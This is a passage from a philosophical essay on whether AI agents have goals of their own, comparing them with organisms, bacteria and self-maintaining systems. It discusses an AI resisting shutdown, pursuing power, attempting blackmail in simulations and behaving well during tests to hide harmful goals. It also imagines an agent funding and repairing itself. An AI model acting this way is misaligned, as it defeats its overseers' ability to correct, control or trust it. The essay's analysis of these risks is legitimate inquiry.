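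They also argue that maximising a reward is the wrong model for many biological goals, which are limits to stay within. Suppose an animal must keep its risk of death at or below 5%. Foraging all day brings 100 units of food at a 10% risk, so staying at home, with no food and no risk, is better. But tossing a coin to choose between the two brings 50 units on average at a 5% risk, which is within the limit and so better than staying at home. No single reward can produce this ranking, because the coin toss's expected reward lies halfway between the other two. If foraging scores below staying at home, the coin toss must too. These goals do differ in form from maximising a reward, but engineers can also give an agent limits, so the difference doesn't show whose goals they are.

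López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, agree that an ordinary artefact's purpose comes from outside it, but they don't think this alone separates every organism from every possible machine. They distinguish *autonomy*, in which a system regenerates the constraints it depends on, from *goal-directedness*, in which it keeps itself viable, and from *agency*, in which it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. A further condition, *open-endedness*, is the ability to change what counts as viable. Current AI agents can plan many steps ahead, which resembles agency, but they regenerate almost nothing that they depend on. Bacteria regenerate much of what they depend on but can't plan that far ahead.

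One could also say that training plays the role natural selection has in selected-effect theories. The maze agent's response to the exit would then have a function, since it exists because it lowered the loss. But that would not make the agent the beneficiary of its own behavior.

### Predicting what an agent will do

For many purposes, it may not matter whether an agent's goals are its own. A homing torpedo can sink a ship even though its goal came from its makers. People can study an agent's behaviour to learn what it will do, or what harm it may cause, without deciding whether anything is at stake for it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) takes this approach and defines goal persistence as continuing to pursue a goal by new means when earlier ones fail.

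A borrowed goal can produce behaviour that looks like self-preservation. An agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so a capable enough agent might resist being switched off, whatever its task is. Everitt and colleagues mention deception and the pursuit of power and resources as other means that could serve many different goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article, reports that leading AI systems sometimes attempted blackmail in simulations that set their goals against each other. It concludes that AI agents already have "goals of their own", meaning that they pursue ends that the people responsible for them didn't intend and can't fully control. Such goals could be dangerous even if nothing were good or bad for the agent.

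Behaviour alone is not always enough to predict what an agent will do, so the reply goes too far if it claims otherwise. The three maze agents behave identically until someone moves the exit, but anyone who could read their weights would know in advance which would fail. Arghal and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that a system with harmful goals could behave well during a test because doing so served those goals. Predicting what it would do later might require looking inside it. Even then, one would need to know how the system works, but not whether it makes its own parts or has anything to lose.

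### What an artificial system would have to make

To meet Deacon and García-Valdecasas's stricter standard, an artificial system would have to produce its own boundary conditions, including the parts that hold its target, through processes that both limit and support one another. Failure would have to threaten the system itself.

Suppose an AI agent sells programming work and pays for its own servers, which shut down if its account is empty. Like a candle flame, it keeps itself going by what it does. If it also moved to cheaper servers when money ran low, it would have something like Bickhard's recursive self-maintenance. But it would still depend on factories to make its chips. People also depend on outside supplies, such as vitamin C, which they can't make and have to get from food. However, a human body builds nearly all the machinery that uses the vitamin, while the agent buys its machinery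 ready-made.

The gap would be much smaller if the agent ran robots that built and repaired its chips, its power supply and the robots themselves. Its target would then depend on what the whole system needed to keep going, not only on the loss that people had chosen. The fact that people built the first version wouldn't count against it, just as it wouldn't count against a bacterium that chemists had put together. Hamidi and Deacon allow for this possibility, since they think engineers could in principle use other materials to build something that works like the autogen.

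It might be hard to say what an AI agent could lose, because that depends on whether the agent is its robots, a particular run of its program, or its weights. A bacterium that falls apart is gone, but someone could keep a copy of the agent's weights and start it again on other machines. If its account ran out of money and its servers shut down, its robots might rust and that run of the program would end, but the weights would survive unchanged on a disk.
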